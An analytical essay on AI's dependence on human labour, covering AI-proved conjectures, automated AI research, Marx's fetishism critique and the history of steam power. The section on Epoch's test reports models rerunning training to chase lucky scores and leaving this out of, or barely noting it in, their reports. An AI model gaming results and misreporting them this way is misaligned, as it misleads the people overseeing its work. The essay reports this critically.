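When a circular ripple runs inwards, the water rises steeply at the centre, but only for a moment. If the ripple is a millimetre thick and travels a metre, the peak lasts for roughly a thousandth of the journey. The conjecture is that no arrangement of waves can keep them sharply focused for much of the time. A proof has to cover every possible arrangement, in any number of dimensions.

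The model had a great deal of earlier human work to build on. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"), recounts the history. Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991, and Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In 2025 Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the related Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. The Kakeya conjecture concerns shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero volume, but the conjecture says that it must still, in a technical sense, have as many dimensions as the space around it. Mathematicians already knew that local smoothing would imply the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, so the model's proof of local smoothing settled both.

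People also made the tools for checking the proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. Lean proofs normally build on Mathlib, a library in which hundreds of volunteers have written out more than 200,000 theorems. Someone also has to make sure that the statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture, because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes that statement.

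The proof was new. Specialists had worked on the conjecture for 35 years, and no archived text contained a proof of the general case. The proof relies on a newly constructed partial differential equation, which relates rates of change in space and time. This equation isn't part of Sogge's problem but makes it possible to solve. The Lean version was ready a day later.

This result goes beyond the limit as Pasquinelli and Joler worded it in 2020. They described machine creativity as random improvisation within known styles, and a random improvisation in the style of a proof would almost certainly contain a mistake. If their phrase "logical boundaries" covered everything that follows from axioms in the training data, it would include this result, but it would also include every theorem mathematicians have proved, so the limit would not distinguish machines from mathematicians.

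Earlier that month, OpenAI had also released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of these results were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases, and they estimate that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. On 4 December, OpenAI published a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). This time, the model contributed a new object as well as a new argument. The object is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which the conjecture had ruled out.

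A defender of the limit may still object that the model only recombined what it had learned. That description fits one earlier case quite well. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls the result innovative because it brought in existing ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians improved it substantially within weeks. But mathematicians often make progress by connecting distant fields, and nobody regards this as mere imitation when a person does it.

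The computer scientist Anandkumar (2026) argues that the early successes of purely data-driven AI in science may come from luck or from problems close to the training data. She is mainly discussing physical phenomena, where a model trained on one range of conditions may fail in another. Luck is a poor explanation for hundreds of mathematical results, especially those Lean has checked step by step. Closeness to the training data is harder to assess, because nobody has a good way to measure how similar a proof is to the texts a model learned from.

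OpenAI has also made it difficult to trace what its models inherited. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that the company had disclosed almost nothing about the training behind the October release. His *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) suggests that the system might just be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that wouldn't work outside mathematics. This is a reasonable doubt about how general the system is. But if he is right, it would count against the dependence claim, because generated data and an automatic check would have been enough to surpass the best human specialists. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations in future papers, which would at least show which earlier work a proof uses.

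People also do a good deal of work on the proofs after AI has produced them. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes OpenAI's manuscripts as "raw research data" and says the company has asked experts to organise groups to understand them. The proofs are valid without this work, but mathematicians can't do much with them until somebody understands the ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but adds that it doesn't apply to anyone who is happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

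### Can AI improve AI?

If AI could do all the research needed to build better AI, it would no longer need people for further progress. It already does much of the work. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026 describes agents that write code, repair research systems and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

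Epoch AI tested whether two models could each invent a training method on their own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 per cent after Epoch accounted for its method being slower. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report omitted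 them.

The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding that paper's method, without mentioning the paper, and still fell short of the original. So the models did best when they could draw on what people had already discovered, as the dependence claim predicts.

AI proved a conjecture that specialists had failed to settle for decades, but it could not invent a training method that a few researchers had just come up with. This is probably partly because proofs can be checked more reliably. Lean rejects a proof with one wrong step, no matter how often a model submits it. A training experiment takes hours and gives a slightly different score every time, so a model can get a better score by luck. Someone then has to notice that the improvement was luck, as a person did at Epoch.

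*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop, though the workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure counts a one-line instruction the same as a day of rewriting, so it doesn't measure how much work people did.

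All this evidence is about the autumn of 2026. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better on such work than models from a year earlier would have. An engineer who has to approve a change today may not have to next year, and the results do not support Pasquinelli's view that workers "always will be" needed.

### Origin, operation and further progress

The dependence claim is strongest as a claim about origin. Every system described here began with human work, and the language models began with an enormous amount of it. AlphaGo Zero refutes the claim that AI can't come into being without collective data, but it still began with people's know-how, as every other system did. Kirk pointed out that the same is true of bridges and tractors.

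The claim that AI depends on human work while it is running is false for any model that can run on a disconnected computer, although many commercial services still rely on people their users don't see.

AI's further progress depends on people more in some subjects than in others. It already depends on them little in mathematics, because the program Lean can check a proof that nobody has read. In work without a reliable check, such as writing an advertisement or advising a patient, developers still need people to decide what counts as good. Better models may take over many of these judgements, but somebody has to find out what people want if the aim is to give it to them.

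Even if AI did all the research, it would still depend on people for some facts, because it cannot learn the rate in a new Norwegian tax law through self-play. But needing facts about people is different from needing their labour. An entomologist needs fresh observations of ants, but the ants do not do her research. A language model depends on people more than she depends on ants, because it learned its skills as well as its facts from their writing. However, a model that can already read Norwegian and do the sums needs only the text of the new law.

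## Does calling AI "artificial" hide its social origin?

Language models get their skills from the writing and judgement of many people, but the name "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to them. Critics apply Marx's account of commodity fetishism, in which relations between people appear as properties of things, and conclude that the name is part of an ideology. Evidence that the labour exists isn't enough to support that conclusion. Critics also have to explain where the illusion comes from and who benefits from it.

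### Marx's account of fetishism

In *Capital*, Marx starts with people who produce goods independently and meet only as buyers and sellers. A weaver and a tailor don't plan together how much linen or how many coats their town needs. Each learns at the market whether the work was worth doing. If twenty yards of linen exchange for one coat, both treat the ratio as a fact about the goods, like their weight, although nobody could discover it by examining the cloth. According to Marx, the ratio reflects the labour that a society normally needs to produce each good.

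The ratio can also change to the producers' disadvantage. Marx estimated that the power loom halved the labour needed to weave yarn into cloth. English hand-loom weavers worked as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted as only half an hour, so their cloth lost half its value. Other people's use of power looms had ruined them, but they saw it as a falling price.

Marx called this fetishism because it reminded him of religion, in which people treat their own ideas as independent beings. He joked that a table, once it is for sale, "evolves out of its wooden brain grotesque ideas". Levant's *The AI Fetish* (2025) borrows the image for its subtitle, *When Wooden Brains Begin to Think*. Prices have real power over people, since they determine whether a weaver can make a living. For Marx, the error is to regard this power as natural, when it exists only because people produce for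 sale.

A later chapter of *Capital* describes a similar illusion about cooperation. A hundred workers can bring in a harvest that none could manage alone. The employer pays each of them for a day's work, but nothing extra for what they can do together. Since they cooperate only after he has hired them, the added power seems to belong to his capital.

### From the table to the chatbot

Suppose a driver asks a chatbot how to replace a car's brake pads. The chatbot answers in the first person, in six clear steps, and adds a warning about the jack. In 2009 somebody explained the job on a forum, and somebody else corrected a mistake. Mechanics wrote manuals. Years later, contractors compared pairs of answers and chose the clearer ones. Most of these people never heard of one another. The chatbot's developer combined their work in training, but the driver sees only the result, under the company's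 brand, so the knowledge of many people appears to be the machine's own ability.

Levant describes language models in this way, but also makes the bolder claim that machines seem to have minds of their own because companies turn them into commodities, not because they can imitate people. He writes that today's machines are "animated not by technology, but by capital".

The comparison with the table fails here. If someone takes a bolt of linen to an uninhabited island, it no longer has a price, but it still keeps out the cold. A chatbot on a laptop would have no price there either, but it could still explain how to replace brake pads. Marx's account of cooperation therefore fits the chatbot better than his account of prices, because the chatbot really has the ability and the illusion is about who supplied it.

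People can also see a mind in a program that isn't for sale. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements into questions. If someone typed "You hate me", it might reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary, who could have learned how it worked, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains such reactions by the way people understand language. Readers work out what a writer must have meant by choosing those words, so they have to imagine a writer, and they do the same with fluent text from a machine. Companies didn't create this habit, but they can exploit it by making a chatbot call itself "I".

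### When an illusion becomes an ideology

Critics who call an appearance ideological usually mean that it keeps arising from the way a society works and that it helps some group keep an advantage. A stick half in water looks bent to everyone, but the illusion serves nobody's interest, so it isn't ideological in this sense. Neither is a dealer's lie about a car's mileage, which serves his own interest but isn't systematic. Some critics add that an ideological appearance persists partly because it helps the group, which is much harder to prove.

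There is good evidence that the appearance is systematic. Customers of Amazon Mechanical Turk could send a task to a worker with a line of code, and Bender quotes researchers who praised the chance to use "human computation as a function call". The platform delivered a person's answer in the same way as a computer's, so nobody had to lie to customers to hide the worker. Levant finds something similar in the technical terms "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" learning. These terms hide more than "artificial" does by suggesting that a machine discovers patterns alone, although people chose its data and architecture and decided how to test it.

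Companies also have reasons not to correct this impression. Bender points out that they look better if customers attribute a product's abilities to the software or its engineers. She cites a 2020 estimate that about 80 per cent of the effort in making a machine-learning product goes into data. Some companies have gone further and sold human work as automation. In Amazon's "just walk out" shops, customers could leave without stopping at a till, while workers in India checked what they had taken. Bender's co-author, the sociologist Alex Hanna, tells Jaffe in *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself* that AI is supposed to solve the problem of wages. A shop that seems to need no cashiers appeals to investors, and the cashiers it does employ are in a weak position to ask for higher pay.

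Levant is more concerned with the sense that nobody is in charge. He complains that enthusiasts and people who fear a machine takeover both treat AI as an independent force, so they discuss how to adapt to it or resist it and forget to ask who should direct it. Thomas Meyer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Myth and Fetish*, makes the same point by contrasting technical development with a volcanic eruption. Nobody can stop an eruption, but technical development consists of human decisions, and people still say it "can no longer be stopped". Meyer blames competition, which every firm experiences as an outside force even though the firms together create it. This explanation is closer to Marx's weavers than Levant's talking machine is.

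The critique is less fair to people who fear AI. Someone can know that engineers build AI and still worry that they will build a system they can't control, just as opponents of nuclear weapons know that governments order them.

Companies don't always profit from concealing the labour behind AI, either. Mercor, for instance, has to advertise the professionals it supplies to laboratories. ELIZA and Mercor both count against Levant's claim that the AI fetish is "the necessary outcome of capitalist social relations". The evidence fits the more modest claim that people readily see a mind in fluent text, and that many companies profit from this and have little reason to correct it.

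### McCarthy, Simon and the word "artificial"

The mathematician John McCarthy introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College that he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. Bender says it was a marketing term from the start. The four men needed a label that would cover several problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from cybernetics, the field associated with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. McCarthy supported part of this account in a televised debate in 1973, when he said that he had invented the term while they were trying to get money for the summer study.

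McCarthy can't have chosen the name "artificial intelligence" to hide the people who label data, because the Dartmouth proposal didn't depend on them. It rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Researchers were to supply the descriptions, and they had little reason to hide their own role from the foundation they were asking for money. If the name now hides the work of annotators and forum writers, it does so because the technology has since come to depend on that work.

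Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who took part in the Dartmouth project, disliked the name "artificial intelligence". He and his colleague Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". But in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) he accepted that the name was here to stay and tried to give the adjective a neutral meaning. For Simon, artificial things are those that people make, usually for a purpose. A farm is artificial in this sense, even though its wheat obeys the laws of biology. To understand an artificial thing, one has to know what it is for as well as what it consists of. A sundial and a ship's chronometer share almost no parts, but both are clocks, and the sundial is useless without sun.

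Opponents of the critique can therefore reply that "artificial" already means made by people. On Simon's definition, calling AI artificial even raises the questions that critics want to ask, about who made it and for what purpose.

A critic can answer that words suggest more than they mean, but "artificial" doesn't suggest that a thing made itself or could do without people, whether it describes something real, such as artificial light, or an imitation, such as artificial flowers. The suggestion of independence more likely comes from "intelligence", which people normally attribute to an individual, and from fiction. Bender mentions Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" decades before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence.

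The first half of the Chinese term for AI, 人工 (*réngōng*), combines the characters for "person" and "work". It means "artificial" but also "manual labour", and callers ask for 人工 when they want to get past an automated menu to a human being. People in the Chinese data-labelling business have a saying that there is only as much intelligence as there is 人工. If the word "artificial" were the main reason English speakers overlook the workers behind AI, Chinese speakers ought to be more aware of them. Nobody seems to have tested this, but enthusiasm for thinking machines is common in China too.

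### Simondon's greenhouse flower

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon complained that educated people treat works of art as full of human meaning but machines as mere tools or threats. He argued that machines contain a human reality because they consist of human gestures fixed in working structures. According to Portella's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (2026), he thought people fear robots because they know only how to treat machines as slaves, and so expect a slave revolt.

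This resembles the Marxist critique, but Simondon explained it differently. He thought owners misunderstand their machines as badly as workers do, so a change of ownership wouldn't be enough to correct this. People would also have to learn how machines work. His view is better than Levant's at explaining why Weizenbaum's secretary responded to a program that nobody was selling.

Simondon also had an unusual definition of "artificial", based on how much an object depends on human care. He called a greenhouse flower artificial if gardeners had bred it to have so many petals that it no longer produced fruit, because even though it grew from a seed, it could survive only with their help. An object made in a factory can become less artificial if engineers improve it until its parts support one another and it needs less attention. By this standard, a delivery service whose operators keep stepping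 in when its software fails is highly artificial, while a language model that runs for years on a disconnected computer is much less so. Critics who emphasise AI's need for constant human help should then say that it is more artificial than companies admit.

### Critics who see a different illusion

Kate Crawford uses the word in almost the opposite way. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), from which Levant quotes, she writes that AI systems are "neither artificial nor intelligent", and asks readers to think of miners, assembly-line workers, programmers and people on Mechanical Turk. She objects to the idea that AI is an immaterial intelligence in a "cloud". Her evidence shows that AI is material, but things made of minerals and labour can still be artificial, as a plastic chair is.

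Her account adds mines and power stations to a critique that otherwise concentrates on data, though energy figures need checking. Levant, who follows her here, writes that training GPT-4 took 50 gigawatt-hours, enough for 50,000 American homes for a year. That would be 1,000 kilowatt-hours per home, about a tenth of what an average American home uses, so the correct number of homes is nearer 5,000.

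Bender and Hanna think the illusion is that AI is one thing. In Jaffe's interview, Bender observes that nobody would trust a spellchecker because a spreadsheet adds up correctly, but people make this mistake when two products are both called AI. Success in predicting protein shapes then makes a chatbot or a system for refusing insurance claims seem more credible. Bender and Hanna suggest saying "automation" instead, because it prompts people to ask what goes in, what comes out, whose labour the system uses and who is harmed.

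This is good advice for buyers, and it explains how a label can mislead even when no one says anything false. But Bender also writes that the products are all separate and "purpose-built", which is no longer true of many of them. The same language model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a contract. The name now refers to something more unified than it did when she and Hanna began criticising it.

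The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest argues that AI can hide the user's own mental work as well as the work of the people behind the technology. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), she defines AI as a relationship in which an object seems to take over some of a person's mental work. By this definition, an abacus, a calculator and even an alarm clock can count as AI. For each object, she asks whether it improves people's skills, replaces them harmlessly or displaces them, and how far it hides human labour. An abacus hides none, because somebody who can calculate has to move the beads. She gives chatbots her worst rating.

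One of Guest's examples shows that replacing workers is different from hiding them, though critics often conflate the two. In 1931 Mary Smith woke dockers in London's Limehouse by shooting dried peas at their windows. The alarm clock ended her trade, but Guest rightly rates its hidden labour as "minimal", because the clock doesn't rely on Smith's work. A machine that does hide workers, such as an Amazon shop, may not have replaced them at all.

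Guest's definition, however, may be too broad to show that chatbots hide anything in particular. She holds that all AI involves human cognition "no matter what", and that a machine without people in the loop will never exist. If using the result counts as being in the loop, this is also true of a sundial. In that case, the argument has to rest on the data workers she also describes.

An older and harsher view dismisses the whole research programme as a convenient myth. Its supporters say that AI is presented as a science of the mind but is really a way of reorganising workplaces to give managers more control, and that critics who argue about whether machines can think help distract people from this. This view clearly identifies who benefits, which discussions of fetishism often fail to do. But a system can strengthen managers and also do what its makers say it does, and the view can't explain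 why people with nothing to manage, such as teenagers with homework or retired people planning a holiday, find the technology impressive.

### The labour and the ability

A different kind of objection is that AI's social origin does not settle what AI is. Chemistry grew out of alchemy, but that does not mean chemists are trying to make gold. Similarly, a system that came from human texts might still be an intelligence.

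Levant's reliance on Ilyenkov makes this objection harder to answer. Ilyenkov argued that a person's ability to think is "one hundred percent, a social product". A child raised without other people would learn neither language nor arithmetic. If a social origin showed that a machine doesn't think, it would also show that people don't think. Levant therefore needs another difference between people and machines, and he finds it in taking part in social life and resolving contradictions through action. Whether AI systems do these things is a question about their behaviour, which the history of their training data can't settle.

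The concealment claim can still be true despite this, because it is only that people are misled about where an ability came from. They may be misled about that whatever the ability turns out to be.

Showing that a trained model depends on human labour doesn't show that its ability is fake, though critics sometimes write as if it did. Thousands of people may have labelled a model's pictures, but no hidden person produces its answers, and learning about the labelling doesn't make it any worse at recognising dogs. Exposing the labour did expose a fraud in the original Mechanical Turk, because the man in the cabinet did all the playing. Bender once did a similar job. In the early 1990s she sat in a back room and answered people who thought they were asking a computer for restaurant recommendations, and told them the truth afterwards.

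Rob Lucas writes in Sidecar, New Left Review's online journal, that the critical reflex of pointing to the labour and resources behind AI "falls somewhat flat" against a machine that can follow instructions in ordinary language. He doesn't deny the labour, but he thinks the right response is dread. His worry, which assumes that the machines work, is that a few people at the top of an unstable world power control them.

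Holly Lewis takes a similar position in Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* (2024). She criticises "debunkers" who call AI pure hype or raise the standard each time a model meets it. Yet she also describes AI as the product of millions of workers over a century, including cable technicians, landfill workers and the people who cared for them all. She warns against making famous executives the villains, because this still treats them as the main characters. Levant adopts her term "AI realism" and likewise rejects the view that AI is a statistical trick.

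It is wise to keep the argument separate from claims about what AI can't do, because critics who rely on those claims have to keep revising them. Meyer wrote in 2024 that self-driving cars would probably remain an illusion, when Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in cars without drivers. His points about competition don't depend on that prediction. If anything, the claim that the word "artificial" hides AI's social origin becomes more important as models improve, because people can then overlook the origin of more abilities.

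### Berry on surface and reality

Marx assumed that an investigator could trace a price back to the weavers' labour. Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, doubts that this will remain possible. He begins with YouTube in 2013, when bots posing as viewers produced as much traffic as people did. Some employees feared that the fraud-detection system would start treating the bots as real and the people as fake, which they called "the inversion". Berry uses the term for a wider change in which machine-made culture becomes the standard by which people judge what is authentic.

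His clearest example is someone who uses software to generate endless ambient tracks and has bots play them on a streaming service, which pays a small amount for each play. No musician or listener is needed. Berry argues that ideology critique used to uncover the real conditions beneath a false appearance, but that the two are increasingly hard to tell apart when algorithms produce and interpret so much of culture. AI can also write the critique, and he asks how critics can be sure that the same systems haven't shaped their own judgement.

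He points out that, in practice, readers often can't tell from a paragraph whether a person wrote it, and companies can't always tell whether an expert they hired has secretly used a chatbot. As generated text enters the archive, it also becomes harder to say whose work a model learned from.

But people usually discovered the hidden labour through contracts, wage records and interviews rather than by studying what AI produced. Nobody could have learned from ChatGPT's answers how little the workers in Kenya earned. In Berry's own example, somebody set up the bots and somebody collects the payments, which an investigator can trace. He also reports that Meta removed 1.6 billion fake accounts in one quarter, so Meta had some way of identifying them. Distinguishing appearance from reality has become harder, which gives an advantage to those who own the records.

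### Does it help to know?

Many people have heard about the workers in Kenya and still use chatbots every day. Marx expected something like this. He compared his discovery about value to the discovery that air is a mixture of gases, which left the atmosphere unchanged. A shopper who has read *Capital* still has to pay the price on the label. On this view, fetishism lies in what people do, so it can continue after they stop believing in it.

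This protects the theory from the objection that people know the facts and nothing changes, but it also undermines the case for replacing the word "artificial". If the illusion depends on ignorance, better words and more information should weaken it, and researchers can test whether they do. But if it depends on buying and selling, changing the word will make little difference, and the critique of it matters much less than its proponents suggest.

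*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), the most direct of several experiments on this question, compared names for the same kind of decision-making system. The choice of name affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it, but this doesn't show that the term "AI" makes people forget about workers.

To test the effect of wording, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans several pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said that recommendation systems "power your everyday experiences", while the other said that companies use them to influence what people buy, which is very close to how critics would like journalists to write. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer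 and the AI itself by how responsible they were for various harms, and answered questions about jobs, safety and loss of control.

The wording made almost no difference. When the researchers combined the data for both technologies, twelve of thirteen measures favoured the hypothesis of no effect, and one was inconclusive. Even naming the companies didn't lead people to hold developers more responsible. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks, and their views did change. The data were about 37 times more likely if this reading had affected their confidence in safety testing than if it hadn't. So people can change their minds in one sitting, but a text's content seems to matter more than its choice of verbs. Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure might have an effect that one session doesn't. Most participants had presumably already had years of it, and one session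 of reading carefully worded text could hardly undo that.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), an earlier survey of 954 people, also found no overall difference in trust between humanlike and plain descriptions of invented products.

Research on art gives the critics more support. In a study by Epstein and colleagues (*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, 2020), people read about how an AI artwork was made and then divided the credit among those involved. In one version the work sold at a prestigious auction house, and in another it broke copyright law and led to a fine. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) summarises the study as finding that describing the AI as an "agent" moved some credit and responsibility from the artist to the developer of the technology. This is close to what the concealment claim predicts, because presenting the machine as independent changed which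 people got the credit.

None of these studies tested whether learning about data work changes people's view of AI. The nearest evidence comes from *Computational Thinking with Computer Vision* (2025), which describes a computer science course in which students read about how workers collect and label data. One student remarked that people seldom mention such conflicts when they talk about AI. Another wanted to regulate the labelling industry but not abolish it. The comments suggest that the information was new to at least one student and prompted some thought about policy. But the students had chosen the course, their teachers had assigned the reading, and there was no comparison group.

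There seems to be no controlled experiment on this question, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could have two groups use the same chatbot and tell only one group who wrote, labelled and rated the material behind its answers. They could ask both groups how intelligent the chatbot was, who deserved credit for a good answer, and how much of the subscription fee they would give to the contributors. If the groups differed about credit but not about the chatbot's intelligence, Lucas and the critics of hidden labour could both be right.

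## Does the organisation of work or the pursuit of profit shape the machine?

Marxists who agree that people's work goes into AI still disagree about why machines take the form they do. On a labour-form theory such as Pasquinelli's, engineers take a machine's design from the way people already organise their work. On a value-form theory, machines take their form because firms produce for sale, measure work in money and have to keep up with competitors. Labour-form theorists need to answer the value-form argument, because Babbage took his design from the way de Prony's clerks worked, but the clerks' low wages gave employers little reason to buy the machine.

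Many value-form theorists think that firms only choose among machines that engineers have developed for their own reasons. Suppose every mill makes a bolt of cloth for £10 and sells it for £12. One mill buys a new loom that cuts its cost to £8, so it earns £4 a bolt instead of £2. Whatever the inventor's reasons for developing the loom, it spreads because the other mills must buy it too or lose money once the price falls below £10.

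Ramin Ramtin, whom Pasquinelli discusses in his Deutscher lecture, argued in *Capital and Automation* (1991) that the real test of a machine under capitalism was how much it increased the time people work for their employer's gain, relative to the time that covers their wages. He added that this test is "translated into technical features", so the pursuit of profit would shape the machine's design as well as its sales.

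### Why steam replaced water

In 1784 James Watt patented a steam engine that could turn machinery, but in 1800 British cotton mills still had only 84 of his firm's engines, compared with about a thousand water wheels. Steam did not overtake water until the 1830s. In *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, Malm (2013) argues that the usual explanations for the change are wrong. Water was not scarce, since in 1838 mills used at most 7.2 per cent of the available power on any of eleven rivers in the English textile districts. The largest wheels were more powerful than the largest engines and generally ran more smoothly. Water power was also cheaper, at £59 per unit of horsepower compared with £86 for steam, according to one estimate for 1840.

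Malm argues that employers adopted steam because it gave them more power over labour. A water wheel had to stand where the water fell, often in a valley with few people. The owner had to build a village and bring in workers from the towns, and he couldn't easily replace them if they went on strike. Strikes spread after Parliament repealed the laws against trade unions in 1824. A steam engine could stand in Manchester, where one firm boasted that it replaced workers who hadn't appeared by eight or nine on Monday morning.

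Rivers also ran low in summer, and mill owners had made up the lost time with longer days. The Factory Act of 1833 let them add only half an hour a day to the hours of children and young people. Steam suited shorter hours better. After the Ten Hours Act of 1847, one manager reported that his weavers made as much cloth in the shorter day as they had in twelve hours, because he had sped up the engine.

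A value-form theorist can explain all this by profit. In 1849 the manager of Quarry Bank, a large water-powered mill, calculated that an engine as powerful as his wheel would cost £274 a year more to run. If a mill earned £10 each working day, an engine that prevented 28 days of stoppages a year would cover the extra cost. Competition mattered too. Engineers proposed shared reservoirs to make better use of the rivers, but Malm recounts in *Fossil Capital* that the manufacturers could not bear to cooperate and failed to unite behind the schemes.

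A labour-form theorist would argue that the organisation of work determined what Watt's steam engine had to do, much as de Prony's sheets determined what the Difference Engine had to do. The first cotton factories had brought spinning machines and the people who tended them together under one roof. These machines needed a steady turning motion, whereas earlier steam engines only moved a piston up and down to pump water out of mines. Watt designed his engine to supply the motion that the mills already required.

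These readings mostly explain different things. Malm asks why manufacturers adopted the engine, and the strikes of the 1830s can't explain a design from 1784. Buyers can still change a machine over time, as dog breeders changed dogs without knowing genetics. Cotton spinners wanted smoother motion, and by the mid-1830s the best workshops could supply it. So the pursuit of profit explains why engines spread and partly how they improved, and the arrangement of the mill explains what they had to do, but neither explains the cylinder and the condenser.

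Malm's evidence also allows a less political explanation. In 1826 an anonymous "practical spinner" calculated that water power was £1 10s cheaper per horsepower than steam, but thought the cost of building a village outweighed the saving. Steam may therefore have been cheaper overall. Robert Thom, who built waterworks at Greenock, complained in 1834 that investors preferred Glasgow, although steam power there cost nearly seven times as much. He attributed this to Glasgow's trained population and its position as Scotland's main centre of trade. Only the first reason concerns labour. Malm could reply that manufacturers had to build villages because country people refused to work in factories, so the cost came from a conflict over labour.

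### The exchange of 2024

In his review of *The Eye of the Master*, Kohlbry asked for a concrete account of how workplace relations drive technology. He also criticised the book for leaving out the people AI harms, writing that its method is "not geared toward elevating the voices of those immiserated by these technologies". He found better examples in Kate Crawford and Lilly Irani, who had shown how ways of managing workers developed together with algorithms.

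In *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, Pasquinelli (2024) called this a "blatant political reversal" of his aims. He had written a history of knowledge rather than a study of working conditions. His history credits workers with ideas historians usually attribute to scientists, and he thought describing workers only as victims would hide this contribution. He also suspected that Kohlbry, who had compared signs with commodities in other work, was defending value-form theory without admitting it.

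Pasquinelli answers the complaint about workers' voices well, since a historian of ideas doesn't have to interview warehouse workers. But a historian who credits workers with the ideas behind machines does need evidence of what they knew and did, and Kohlbry is right that the book mostly follows famous figures such as Babbage, Marx and Hayek. Kohlbry also asked how workplace relations change a design. Pasquinelli replied by restating his theory and then attacking value-form theory. Kohlbry's review doesn't depend on value-form theory, so the question remains open even if the attack succeeds.

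### Arguing from resemblance

Pasquinelli accuses theorists on both sides of inferring from a similarity between two structures that one produced the other. He accepts such comparisons at the start of an inquiry but not as its conclusion, and he gives three examples.

The oldest of these theories, a labour theory, comes from a 1934 book that Franz Borkenau wrote for the Frankfurt school of Marxist social theorists. Borkenau argued that modern mechanics came from the workshops of the early seventeenth century, where employers had split skilled crafts into movements so simple that anyone could perform them. In his account, work became a mere quantity, and philosophers such as Descartes extended this way of thinking to the whole universe. According to Tashjean (1984), Borkenau added the passages about workshops as an afterthought, under criticism from more orthodox Marxists.

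In *The Social Foundations of the Mechanistic Philosophy and Manufacture* (1935), Grossmann checked Borkenau's theory against the historical record. Leonardo da Vinci calculated the work of a water wheel in the late fifteenth century, more than a hundred years earlier than the theory allows, and Borkenau never mentions him. The workshops also still depended on skill. When one of the Italians at France's first mirror factory broke his leg, production stopped for ten days because his colleagues said a man had to start learning that job at twelve. Italian silk-makers had divided their work into sixteen processes in the fourteenth century, but this did not lead them to found a science of mechanics.

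Grossmann thought that the science came from observing machines. For example, when people tried to drive two mills from one water wheel, the gearing was inadequate, and this led to research on friction. He also observed that early machines for crushing ore and grinding rags took over heavy work that nobody had divided, which is awkward for the labour theory of automation too.

Pasquinelli's other two examples are value-form theories. Alfred Sohn-Rethel connected the abstract concepts of Greek philosophy with the first minted coins. A coin wears away, but traders treat its value as fixed, and philosophers similarly imagined an unchanging reality behind changing things. Coins and philosophy appeared in the same region at about the same time. This timing is consistent with coins having shaped philosophy, but also with growing trade having encouraged both.

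In *The Digitally Disposed* (2021), Seb Franklin explains the rise of digital technology through what he calls the "informatics of value". As Pasquinelli describes it, the theory relies on value and information having the same form. Money makes linen and coats comparable by giving each a price, and a computer turns both pictures and songs into numbers. This likeness alone doesn't show that money was the model, since a library catalogue also gives every book a number, whatever its subject.

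Mathematicians call two structures isomorphic if their parts can be paired one to one in a way that keeps all the relations between the parts. An accounts office where three clerks work one after another is isomorphic to a program with three routines in a row, but so is any other sequence of three steps, such as the day's meals. The relation also holds in both directions, so one can't infer from it whether a programmer copied the office or the firm rearranged the office to suit the program.

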